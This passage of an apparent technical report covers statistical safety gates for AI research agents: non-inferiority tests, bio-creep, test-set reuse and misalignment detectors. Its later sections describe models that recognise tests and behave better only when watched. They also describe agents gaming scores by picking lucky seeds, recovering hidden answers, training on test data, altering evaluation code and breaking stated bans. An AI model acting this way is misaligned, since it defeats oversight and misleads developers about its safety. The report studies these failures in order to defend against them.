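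Wu and colleagues also ran the procedure on a small image classifier. In the first round, the best of three candidates gained 11.7 percentage points on the development data and 11.9 on confirmation, so the gate accepted it. In the second, the best candidate gained 0.43 points on the development data, but the gain disappeared on 25,000 fresh comparisons, where the candidate corrected 401 of its parent's errors and made 405 new ones. Each confirmation took about half a minute of computing, compared with about four hours for training and development tests. Two attempts can't establish the procedure's error rate, but they show that a little extra computing can expose a candidate that came out ahead by chance.

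In the 1,000-variant example, the developer could screen with the original gate, then run a confirmation test on the 20 accepted variants with the highest programming scores. With 1,200 fresh prompts each and a limit of 29 failures, an acceptable finalist would pass about 87% of the time and an unacceptable one about 0.2% of the time. Even if all 20 finalists were unacceptable, the chance of confirming any of them would be under 4%. Confirmation would add 24,000 prompts to the 500,000 used for screening, far fewer than a strict test of every variant would need.

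The developer has to choose the finalists before anyone sees the confirmation results, and should adopt the highest-ranked finalist that passes. Picking the one with the best confirmation score would bring back some of the selection bias. If the developer plans to rerun the recipe on another model, they also need fresh training runs, as Wu and colleagues point out. These cost far more than fresh questions.

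## How a series of acceptable changes can add up to a large loss

Confirming results on fresh data limits false passes, but a model can become much less safe even if every pass is correct. The gate's margin allows a small loss, and if each accepted variant becomes the new baseline, the next variant can lose that much again.

The earlier non-inferiority test, with 6,500 questions per model and a 2-point margin, passes a variant that is truly 1 point worse than its baseline about 34% of the time. These passes are correct under the test's rule because a 1-point loss is within the margin. If an agent proposes 60 such variants, each built on the last accepted one, about 20 will pass, and the final model will be about 20 points worse than the first.

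A larger test doesn't help. With four times as many questions, the same variant passes about 80% of the time, because the test more reliably shows that the loss is under 2 points.

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011) describes it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next generation of trials. Drug margins are typically chosen to preserve at least half of the existing treatment's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. If four successive drugs each kept exactly half the effect of the one before, the fourth would keep about 6% of the original effect.

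*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern that acceptable losses could also add up in coronary stents and implantable valves if manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. Trials of these devices often used relative margins above 1.5, which allow the risk of a bad outcome to rise by half. Over three generations, the risk could more than triple.

Anything that makes a real difference harder to detect speeds up the decline. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* describes how the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to 8–10% when 10% of participants switch to the other treatment but the analysis still counts them in their original group. An unreliable LLM judge would have a similar effect on a safety gate, since it also shrinks the measured difference between two models.

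### Model updates as a stream of tests

Feng and colleagues studied bio-creep in medical software that learns from data. At each step in their framework, the developer may propose any new model, including a worse one, and a new batch of patient data arrives. An approval policy then tests the new model on those data.

They draw an arrow on a graph for each update that meets their rule, which requires the new model to be non-inferior on every metric and better on at least one. Two arrows in a row don't guarantee an arrow from the first model to the third. Suppose the metrics are sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), each with a 5-point margin. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Each update meets the rule, but together they don't, because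 they leave the model 1.25 points worse on both metrics.

Feng and colleagues compared six policies:

- Fixed keeps the first model forever.
- Blind accepts every proposal.
- Reset compares each proposal with the last accepted model, at the 5% level.
- Baseline compares each proposal with the first model, at the 5% level.
- BAC, for "bad approval count", compares each proposal with every model accepted so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
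- BABR, for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", makes the same comparisons but allows more errors when the models are improving.

They ran each simulation 50 times. The table gives specificity; sensitivity showed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Gradual decline: final | Rise, then ups and downs: final | Retraining on more data: average over the run | Large improvements: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
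| Fixed | 0.787 | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.712 | 0.928 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.879 | 0.770 |
| Baseline | 0.778 | 0.749 | 0.884 | 0.778 |
| BAC | 0.781 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.858 | 0.757 |

The gradual-decline simulation lasted 200 steps and repeatedly traded specificity for sensitivity or the reverse. Under Reset, specificity fell by 6.8 points and sensitivity by 7.3 after an average of fewer than nine updates, and both losses exceeded the 5-point margin. Under BAC, specificity fell by only 0.6 points.

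Baseline also prevented most of that decline, but it failed in the second simulation, where the proposed models improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Once the models were much better than the first one, Baseline accepted updates that lost much of the gain, because the updated models still beat the first. Reset did well in this simulation, so neither comparison is enough alone.

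The main drawback of BAC's caution was delay. When the developer retrained on accumulating data, BAC's average specificity was 2.1 points below Reset's and 7.0 points below Blind's. When the proposals brought large improvements, it was 1.7 points below Reset's and 3.7 points below Blind's. By the end of both simulations, however, BAC and Reset were within 0.2 points of each other. A developer who replaces models every few days might mind the delay much more than a manufacturer of medical software would.

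### How BAC limits bad approvals

BAC tests a proposal against the accepted models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Each comparison can use the proposal's full error level, because an unacceptable model can be approved only if it passes a comparison it should fail. Adding comparisons therefore doesn't increase the chance of a bad approval.

In the simulations, the policy limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. Each proposal uses part of that budget, and that part becomes available again once the test leaves the window. Spread evenly, the budget allows an error level of about 1.3% per proposal. Without a window, the levels would shrink towards zero, as they do with alpha-spending.

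The guarantee applies to each window separately, so over 1,500 steps the policy could allow about 20 bad approvals. But approving a bad model doesn't lower the standard for later models, because they must also match every earlier accepted model to within the margin.

BABR is a form of alpha-investing that prevents an agent from building up its error budget with harmless changes. An accepted model earns extra budget only if it tests as superior to the current benchmark and replaces it, so an agent earns nothing by alternating between two equally good models.

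### When conditions change

These guarantees assume a constant patient population. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when it changes. When every model's performance rose and fell together, so that the same updates remained acceptable, BAC's error rate hardly changed. But when the proposed models were worse on average and better only at certain times, BAC accepted some of them during their good periods. Final specificity was 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for never updating. Average specificity over the whole run was also 2.4 points lower.

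*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) assumes a limit on how much the population changes in each step, which also limits how much any candidate's error can rise in that step. Small population changes could still accumulate, just as small model changes do.

This problem also applies to language models. Users find new tasks for them and attackers invent new jailbreaks, so a variant that looked safer on last month's prompts may be less safe on this month's. Feng and colleagues also assume that every step comes with new, representative data with known outcomes, and most of their simulations use at least 200 observations per step. But a research agent can propose variants much faster than a developer can collect and label new prompts.

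The lesson about baselines applies here more readily than the error guarantee does. A gate that compares each variant only with its predecessor has the same weakness as Reset, however the models behave. Comparing with every earlier model could take a lot of compute after a hundred acceptances, but a developer could keep only the first model and those that set a new record on some safety metric. The kept models need to answer the same fresh prompts as the variant, because a stored record score is probably partly due to luck.

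Even BAC can't control errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive review every couple of years, with an automated policy approving updates in between.

### Reusing one test set for successive changes

Fresh test data can be expensive, so *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) looks for ways to test successive updates on the same data. In its setup, the developer learns only whether each proposal is accepted, but can use those results to choose later proposals, so 15 proposals create 32,767 possible tests across all the histories of acceptance and rejection. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among these tests leaves about 0.0003% for each.

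Passing an accepted proposal's share of the budget on to later tests makes better use of it. The thresholds can also be relaxed when the proposals are similar, because similar models don't each get an independent chance of passing by luck. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 proposals, dividing the budget equally led to about two approved updates on average, compared with 5.5 for the paper's best method.

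Another simulation tested a gate without such a correction. The developer started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse, and the test set had only 100 cases. Whenever a change passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. The gate tested each of 50 proposals at the 10% level and accepted at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, its test results indicated that the model's AUC, the probability of ranking a random sick patient above a random healthy one, had risen by at least 0.02. The true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average.

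The corrected methods kept the chance of any bad approval at or below 10%. Applying them to a thousand variants would be much harder, because the number of possible accept/reject histories doubles with each proposal. The developer would have to reserve most of the allowed error probability for a few likely histories, such as those where the gate accepts nearly everything.

### Preapproved changes in medical regulation

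The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

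The FDA set out the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and published the current edition in August 2025. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a planned final guidance on such plans for medical devices in general. These documents are recommendations, but a statute gives the FDA the power to authorise plans.

Several parts of the 2024 guidance protect against bio-creep. It recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. The manufacturer should also assess each change separately, explain how the changes affect one another, and describe their cumulative effect. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the change doesn't go ahead.

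The law also prevents competitors from lowering the standard through a chain of comparisons. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the new device must match the version that existed before any changes were made under that plan. A modified version can become the standard for new devices only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

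A research agent's work would fit poorly into such a plan. The FDA wants specific changes that the manufacturer can describe and test, but an agent's proposals are useful partly because nobody listed them beforehand. A developer could still preapprove a narrow class of changes, such as adjustments to the learning rate within a stated range, and require a person to decide on the rest.

### Keeping an anchor

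An anchor is a comparison model that the developer never replaces. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparison drug's original placebo-controlled trials.

Suppose the gate from the start of this section keeps its 2-point margin against the last accepted model but also requires the loss against an anchor to be less than 3 points. With 6,500 questions, a variant that is truly 1 point below the anchor passes the anchor comparison about 80% of the time. The chance of passing falls to about 34% at 2 points below, 5% at 3 points, and about 0.2% at 4 points. An agent that makes enough attempts may still get slightly past the limit, but the decline will slow sharply at around 3 points instead of continuing to 20.

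A single anchor, like Baseline, doesn't protect later improvements. In most of their experiments, Feng, Pennello and colleagues kept comparing proposals with the first model but raised the required improvement after each acceptance, by 1 point of AUC in the simulations. The requirement can't keep rising for long on a safety metric that is already close to perfect. A developer could instead keep the old anchor and add another whenever a model shows a clear safety improvement.

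Anchors also become less useful with age. A model that can't work alone for a full day can't show how a safe model behaves on a day-long task. For new abilities, the developer needs absolute limits until it has a suitable model to compare with.

### Changes that fail only in combination

Two changes can cause a larger loss together than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a training recipe preserves refusals by including refusal examples in the data and penalizing drift from an earlier safe model. One agent removes the examples to make room for programming data, and another lowers the penalty to speed up learning. The baseline complies with 1% of harmful requests and each variant with 1.5%, because the other protection still works. With both changes, the rate might be 6%. Each variant would pass a 3% limit, but the merged recipe would fail.

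Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other. Consistency training is probably an example, because Africa and Mani found that it made Llama models much more sycophantic only if they had not already learned to follow instructions. A developer who approved consistency training on the instruction-following models and separately shortened the earlier training could unexpectedly end up with a much more sycophantic model.

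The developer only needs to test the combinations of changes it will use. It can't test every combination, since twenty changes make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total. If each variant includes all the changes accepted so far, its test also covers their interactions. The risk of missing a harmful interaction is greater when several agents work in parallel from the same baseline, because no test has covered their changes together. The developer then has to train a model with the merged recipe and put that model through the gate too.

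### Testing in batches and finding the culprit

Developers can also test changes together to save training runs. Suppose they train one model with 16 changes. If it passes, they accept the whole batch. If it fails, they train a model with only the first eight changes and see whether it fails too. That shows which half contains the change that caused the failure, and they keep halving until one change remains. This method, called bisection, takes five training runs, including the first, instead of 16.

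The number of runs that bisection saves depends on how many changes are unacceptable. If 1% are, about 85% of batches of 16 contain none, and a batch takes around 1.6 runs on average. At 5%, only 44% of batches contain none. At 30%, almost every batch contains at least one, so bisection saves few or no runs.

Noise makes the search less reliable. If each of the four halving tests is right 95% of the time, there is about a 19% chance that at least one is wrong, and the developer may blame a harmless change. Differences between training seeds add to the problem, so it is worth retraining without the suspected change to see whether the failure disappears.

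A batch of changes can also pass because a safety gain from one offsets a loss from another. The merged model may be acceptable, but the loss will reappear if the developer later removes the helpful change.

Sometimes the full batch fails but both halves pass. This may be noise, or a change in one half may be interacting with a change in the other. To find such a pair, the developer keeps the first half in place while bisecting the second, then does the reverse. For 16 changes, this takes nine runs in total, while testing every pair would take 120.

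If that search finds no pair either, the cause may be bio-creep. Sixteen changes that each lose half a point add up to an 8-point loss, and each half of the batch loses 4 points. A gate with a 5-point limit would reject the batch but, given a precise enough test, pass both halves. Bisection can't isolate one change as the cause because all 16 contribute equally. The developer has to decide which of the 16 improvements are worth their share of the loss.

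## How regression tests become overfit

The error rates above are valid only while a test score reflects how a model behaves outside the test. A suite is overfit when variants score well on it for reasons that don't carry over to other prompts. This can happen in three ways, which differ in who learns about the test.

Even if the research agent never sees a prompt, it can learn from earlier results by keeping every change that raised the score, including changes that only happened to suit the 500 prompts in the suite. The score then no longer measures how a variant would do on new prompts of the same kind.

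A regression suite can become overfit when the training data resembles its tests. If the data contains refusals of requests phrased like those in the suite, the model may refuse that phrasing but comply when a user words the request differently. The score still fairly measures refusal of requests in that style, but not refusal in general.

The model can also learn to tell tests from real use and behave better when it recognises a test. Its score then measures only how it behaves during tests.

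Hiding the test questions blocks only some of this learning. Chen and colleagues hid the questions from their agents but returned a separate score for each benchmark after every submission. Each attempt started in a fresh session, but the agents kept what they had learned in a memory file. The agents also searched the web before each proposal, so they could presumably read how others had built the public benchmarks.

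### How much a pass or fail can reveal

Hoeffding's bound gives a worst-case limit on how far a measured rate can stray from the true one. For n independent test items, the chance that the measured rate is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Keeping that chance below δ therefore takes

n = ln(1 ÷ δ) ÷ (2ε²)

With an error of 2 percentage points and a 5% risk, a single variant needs about 3,750 items.

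Now suppose the developer tests 1,000 variants on the same items and wants at most a 5% risk that any of the results is too low by more than 2 points. If the agent's proposals don't depend on the results, each variant gets a thousandth of the allowed risk:

n = ln(1,000 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 12,400

If the agent learns whether each variant passed, its second proposal can depend on the first result, its third on the first two, and so on. There are then about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ variants that it might propose, and the guarantee has to cover them all:

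n = (1,000 × ln 2 + ln(1 ÷ 0.05)) ÷ (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 870,000

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) uses these formulas in a system that automatically tests each new version of a model. A gate that compares each variant with a baseline has to estimate two rates, and the formulas then give about 53,000 and 3.5 million items. A fresh test set for each variant would need even more, about 12.4 million items in total for the absolute test.

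A guarantee against any possible search requires the larger figure, but an ordinary search may do little damage even if the test set has far fewer items. But the calculation also assumes that the agent sees only pass or fail. If the gate returned a score rounded to the nearest percentage point, each test would have 101 possible results instead of two, and the same argument would require about 5.8 million items.

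As a compromise, Renggli and colleagues also propose replacing the test set as soon as a variant passes. Until then, the only possible history of results is a series of failures, so 12,400 items are enough. By the same calculation, replacing the set after 20 passes would require about 123,000 items. Replacing the set after each pass works well only if passes are rare, and in the week-long run on the 32B model, 267 of 340 submissions passed. When most variants pass, the developer could instead replace the set after the first failure, but at that run's failure rate each set would last for only about five variants.

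Renggli and colleagues' system calculates how many items a rule needs and raises an alarm when the test set is used up. Developers can then use the old set for their own experiments. For 32 versions, a 1-point error and 99.99% reliability, a rule that compares each version's accuracy with its predecessor's needs about 267,000 items if developers don't see the results and 642,000 if they do. If the rule also allows at most 10% of answers to change between versions, it needs about 29,000 and 67,000, because two models that mostly agree are easier to compare. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month practical at two seconds per label, but judging whether an answer would help a poisoner takes much longer.

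### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a held-out set can produce a good score from noise. They generated random data with 10,000 attributes and random labels, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They split the data into a training set and a held-out set of 10,000 examples each. They kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 with the strongest correlations into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and about 50% on fresh data. A research agent could make the same mistake by combining hundreds of small recipe changes that each seemed to help on the hidden prompts.

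Their remedy, the reusable holdout, limits what the analyst learns. For each query, an algorithm called Thresholdout compares the results on the training set and the held-out set. If the two are close, it returns the training result, which the analyst could have calculated anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. It stops answering once it has done this a fixed number of times. In the same experiment, Thresholdout correctly reported that the classifier was no better than chance, to within its 4-point threshold.

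The number of items needed grows slowly with the number of queries and depends mainly on how often the analyst overfits. For a safety gate, the training set would be a suite that agents may use freely, and the held-out set would be hidden prompts from the same source. The formal guarantee requires many items, though, and Dwork and colleagues used a smaller threshold and less noise in their experiment than their proof requires.

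*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. A team sees a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder by attacking a simulated leaderboard that scored yes-or-no predictions on 4,000 items. The attacker submits random answers, keeps the submissions that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each item. After 1,000 submissions, this should yield a score of about 61% on the leaderboard's items and 50% on any others. In the experiment, the ordinary leaderboard became badly biased, while the Ladder's error stayed small. In theory, going from 10 to 1,000 submissions can raise an ordinary leaderboard's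 error tenfold, but it raises the Ladder's error bound by less than 50%.

That attack requires controlling the answer to each item, which a research agent can't do if it submits weights and never sees the prompts. Each of its proposals changes many answers at once, which makes this kind of overfitting much harder.

The Ladder has limits as a safety gate. It guarantees an accurate estimate only of the best score so far, but a gate needs an accurate estimate for every variant it accepts. It also protects less well when one participant holds several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A developer whose agents share their findings should therefore treat them as a single participant.

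### Why reused tests have often held up

In practice, researchers have reused popular benchmarks for years with less damage than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and by 3–15% on CIFAR-10, but each percentage point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their designers could learn from more previous results. The new images were probably slightly harder.

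Results from competitions are similar. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, whose public leaderboard used 3,600 test items, and found that the differences between public and private scores were mostly within the range expected by chance. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites a later study of many Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues as further evidence that gains on reused tests largely carry over to new data.

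Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that researchers are in effect following the Ladder algorithm if they use the held-out set only to check whether a new model is clearly better than the last.

Bertran and colleagues propose another, which is that successful methods are simple to describe. If a short message can recreate a model's performance, the model can't depend on many quirks of the test set, because they wouldn't fit in the message. The researchers tested this with research agents based on Claude Opus on eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. One agent searched for a good model using scores from a hidden validation set. A second agent then tried to match the result using only the training data and a prompt of a few dozen tokens (words or parts of words).

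Prompts of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce most of the performance. One recipe with about 30 non-standard choices could be compressed to 16 tokens but not to 8. Agents told only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 test items, this one-bit feedback guarantees an error of no more than 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the last.

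### When agents do the searching

The same agents overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score above all else. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The advantage disappeared when a fresh agent tried to recreate those models from a short prompt. This check caught every inflated checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the others.

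Results on MLE-bench, a benchmark on which agents enter past Kaggle competitions, are harder to interpret. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Toledo and colleagues (2025) in which choosing an agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Part of that gap would exist without any overfitting, because choosing the highest test score also favors entries that scored well partly by luck.

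Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the apparent overfitting to noisy evaluation. Agents had reported their own scores, bugs had inflated some of them, and random differences in how agents split the data had let weak solutions through. AIRA2 tests every candidate on the same hidden data and chooses the final entry using separate data that played no part in the search. It would have beaten an average of 81.5% of human competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, so a longer search still helped.

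A coding agent in *cua-speedrun* (2026) overfit almost completely. It had to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on the 32 would predict its score on all of them. The agent worked with results from six models, and the researchers hid the results from a seventh. As the agent proposed 34 methods, the prediction error on the six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

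Six models are so little data that 34 attempts were enough to overfit to them. Overfitting to a suite of several thousand prompts should take many more attempts, but the suite can contain less independent information than its size suggests. If the prompts are rewordings of 25 requests, an agent may only need to find changes that work on those 25.

The reasons for mild overfitting probably don't fully apply to a tireless agent. People tend to ignore tiny gains, but an agent can keep every one, and some of the agents in the 1,601-method study resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The one-bit experiments by Bertran and colleagues allowed only 50 submissions, with a neutral instruction to try a range of approaches, so they can't establish whether successful methods would stay simple after 1,000 submissions.

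A short description also guarantees less for safety than for accuracy. "Refuse anything that looks like a HarmBench prompt" fits into very few tokens. A model trained that way could do equally well on new HarmBench prompts, pass the compression check and satisfy Hoeffding's bound, but still be unsafe elsewhere, because both guarantees cover only new items from the same source as the test. The agents that optimised a single prompt-injection benchmark produced a model that became worse on another, and testing on more prompts from the first benchmark would not have revealed this.

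### Selecting with a detector and training against it

Some researchers worry that any use of a misalignment test will eventually teach models to evade it. In a 2025 forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, mattmacdermott argues that how developers use the test matters a great deal.

Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one whose goals are what the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains a model with a random idea, discards it if it fails, and tries another idea until one passes, Bayes' rule gives

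P(aligned | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

Suppose the developer instead penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. If a small change to the weights would make a misaligned model pass while leaving it misaligned, training will probably find that change. The final model passes, but the chance that it is aligned is still about 10%.

The argument holds for random, independent ideas, however many the developer tries. The benefit still depends on the test and on the share of ideas that work. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to only about 2%.

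A commenter on the post objects that real ideas are correlated, because alignment may be easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance of alignment. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance falls to 10%, and if it comes on the third, to about 1%. A developer who retries until something passes will always succeed eventually, so the pass provides no evidence unless the developer also counts the failures. Variants from one research run often share a technique, which makes them closer to the extreme case than to independent ideas.

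Feedback weakens the argument further, as mattmacdermott partly concedes. Developers normally use earlier validation scores to choose what to try next, and they often look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first variant that passes. He still expects much less overfitting than from training directly on the test.

The effect of feedback depends on whether the test keeps missing the same faults. Suppose that 90% of the misaligned models have obvious faults and pass only 2% of the time, while the other 10% have faults the test rarely detects and pass 82% of the time. The pass rate for misaligned models is still 10%, so 50% of the models that pass the first round are aligned, as before. The agent then bases its next proposals on the models that passed, and each new variant inherits its predecessor's type. Among variants that pass the second round, 57% are aligned. Applying Bayes'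 rule again with the original 10% pass rate would wrongly give 90%. The first round removed most of the models with faults the test can detect, so repeating the same kind of test adds little, even with fresh prompts.

A research loop therefore falls between random selection and direct training. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many imperfect measures of alignment. Developers must decide which measures to train on and which to hold in reserve. If an agent sees a safety score after each of 1,000 variants and tries to raise it, that score is no longer in reserve, even if it never enters a training objective.

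### Models that recognise a test

A variant that recognises tests can pass them even if the agent learned nothing from earlier scores and the training data contained nothing like the prompts. Suppose a variant gives harmful answers to 4% of requests in real use, but recognises half of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. Its expected failure rate on the test is 2%. It would pass the earlier gate, with 500 prompts and a limit of 15 failures, 95% of the time. A variant with the same 4% failure rate in real use that recognised none of the prompts would pass 15% of the time.

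Selection can make models that recognise tests more common, even if training never makes any individual model better at recognising them. If 10% of the unacceptable variants recognise half the prompts and the rest recognise none, the first group makes up 41% of the unacceptable variants that pass. With 1,000 prompts and a limit of 30 failures, its share rises to about 65%, because the larger test catches more of the other unacceptable variants but almost none of the first group.

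Developers can look for test recognition by asking a model to sort test conversations from real ones, or by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Neither method is conclusive, because a model may identify a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, or recognise a test without writing that down. Developers can check more directly by comparing the model's behaviour on tests with its behaviour in similar real conversations. To find out whether recognition rises during training, they would repeat these measurements at several points.

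The week-long runs by Chen and colleagues provide limited evidence about evaluation awareness. Of the 567 submissions scored across both models, only ten were rejected despite passing the over-refusal gate, so the evaluation-awareness gate changed the outcome for at most ten. Both models were fine-tuned open models, and the result doesn't establish how often frontier models recognise tests or whether they do so more after long reinforcement learning. If the gate relied on what the models wrote, it would also have missed any that recognised a test without saying so.

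## Keeping the tests valid: hidden data, fresh tests and a separate evaluator

Training variants can overfit to the tests even if nobody tries to cheat. Research agents also try to raise their scores directly, so developers need defences against both.

### Agents that go after the score

The nine agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment were never given the correct answers to the test, but they gamed the score anyway. Besides the two shortcuts in the company's public summary, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents picked lucky random seeds, exploited clues about which model had written an answer, and recovered some hidden answers from the scores. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, and when the team patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

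The agents recovered 97% of the performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but they could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively made the test set a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The 97% is therefore probably somewhat too high. The best method recovered 94% on new mathematics data, which suggests that much of the gain was real, although the team could retune the method's settings for that data. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

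The evidence on production models is thin. Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4, and its gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. They suspect that they measured the larger model's own preferences too crudely. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the more ordinary job of turning a base model into a useful assistant. Each agent had ten hours on one H100 GPU, internet access and no starter code. It had to raise the score of one of four small base models on one of seven benchmarks, which ranged from school mathematics to health advice. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. On narrow targets,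 agents sometimes beat the developers. One reached 89% on a test of function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), compared with 67% for Google's version of the same model.

Newer agents do better. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 36.5% with one of the four base models, whose official version scored 44.8%.

PostTrainBench forbade agents to train on test data, alter the evaluation code or submit someone else's model. An LLM judge read each run's code, and a flagged run got the untrained model's score. In an extended evaluation, the judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for contamination (test material in the training data). Some agents used test questions directly, and others disguised them or aimed new training data at the questions their model had got wrong. One agent submitted someone else's model. Another acknowledged a ban on using a paid service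 to write training data, then broke it about four and a half hours later, probably because the instruction was no longer in its working memory.

Claude Opus 4.6 had 12 of the flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their results only partly support this, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites earlier tests in which OpenAI's o3 also gamed the scoring, in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

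Explicit rules seem to help. When *BAITBENCH* (2026) removed four rules against specific kinds of cheating from the PostTrainBench instructions, agents cheated in four of five runs. That is a very small sample, and the agents flagged for cheating in PostTrainBench had read the rules, so developers can't rely on instructions alone.

### An evaluator the agent cannot alter

In an early version of PostTrainBench, an agent changed the evaluation code to inflate its score. A developer can prevent this by keeping the evaluation scripts where the agent can't write to them, as in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026).

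Requiring agents to submit model weights instead of predictions also stops them from bypassing the model they were supposed to train. Wen and colleagues accepted predictions, so right answers earned the same score however the agent got them. In the 1,601-method study, the agents submitted weights and the evaluator ran the model itself. This takes more computing power, because the evaluator has to load and query every variant.

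An agent can still influence a separate evaluator. In one PostTrainBench run, an agent did so through a file it submitted with the weights, though it disclosed this in its final message. A stricter evaluator would accept only the weights and use its own copy of everything else.

A separate evaluator can also be flawed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an audit of 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks, in which 16% had scoring programs that an agent could exploit. Isolation stops an agent from changing a scoring program but doesn't fix flaws already in it. The developer should have someone attack the evaluator before the research agents start work, and should expect to miss some weaknesses, as Wen and colleagues did.

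### Tests the agent doesn't know about

Hiding the questions helps little if the agent knows the benchmark's name and can find a copy online. Since August 2026, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, has given a score of zero to coding attempts in which it catches the model taking a reference solution from the web. Cutting off web access may guard against this without worsening the agents' results. Chen and colleagues detected no loss when they reran their sycophancy experiment without web access, but they did this only once.

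Chen and colleagues also never mentioned the held-out benchmarks to their agents. They held out a separate set of text-adventure games for power seeking and a different dataset on summaries for hallucination.

Another option is to hide tests that combine what the visible tests check separately. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes SpecBench, a coding benchmark with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combine them. A safety suite could similarly have visible tests of single requests and hidden tests in which a user spreads the same request over a long conversation.

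The hidden test has to be different enough to expose a shortcut. Wen and colleagues included harder questions, some from other sources, but the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and coding still worked because both sets had the same patterns. They recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

Hidden tests make more work for the developer, who has to write them privately and can't show an agent the failures it needs to repair. They also lose value with use, because a score used in choosing a variant is no longer independent evidence about that variant.

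### Less feedback and fewer queries

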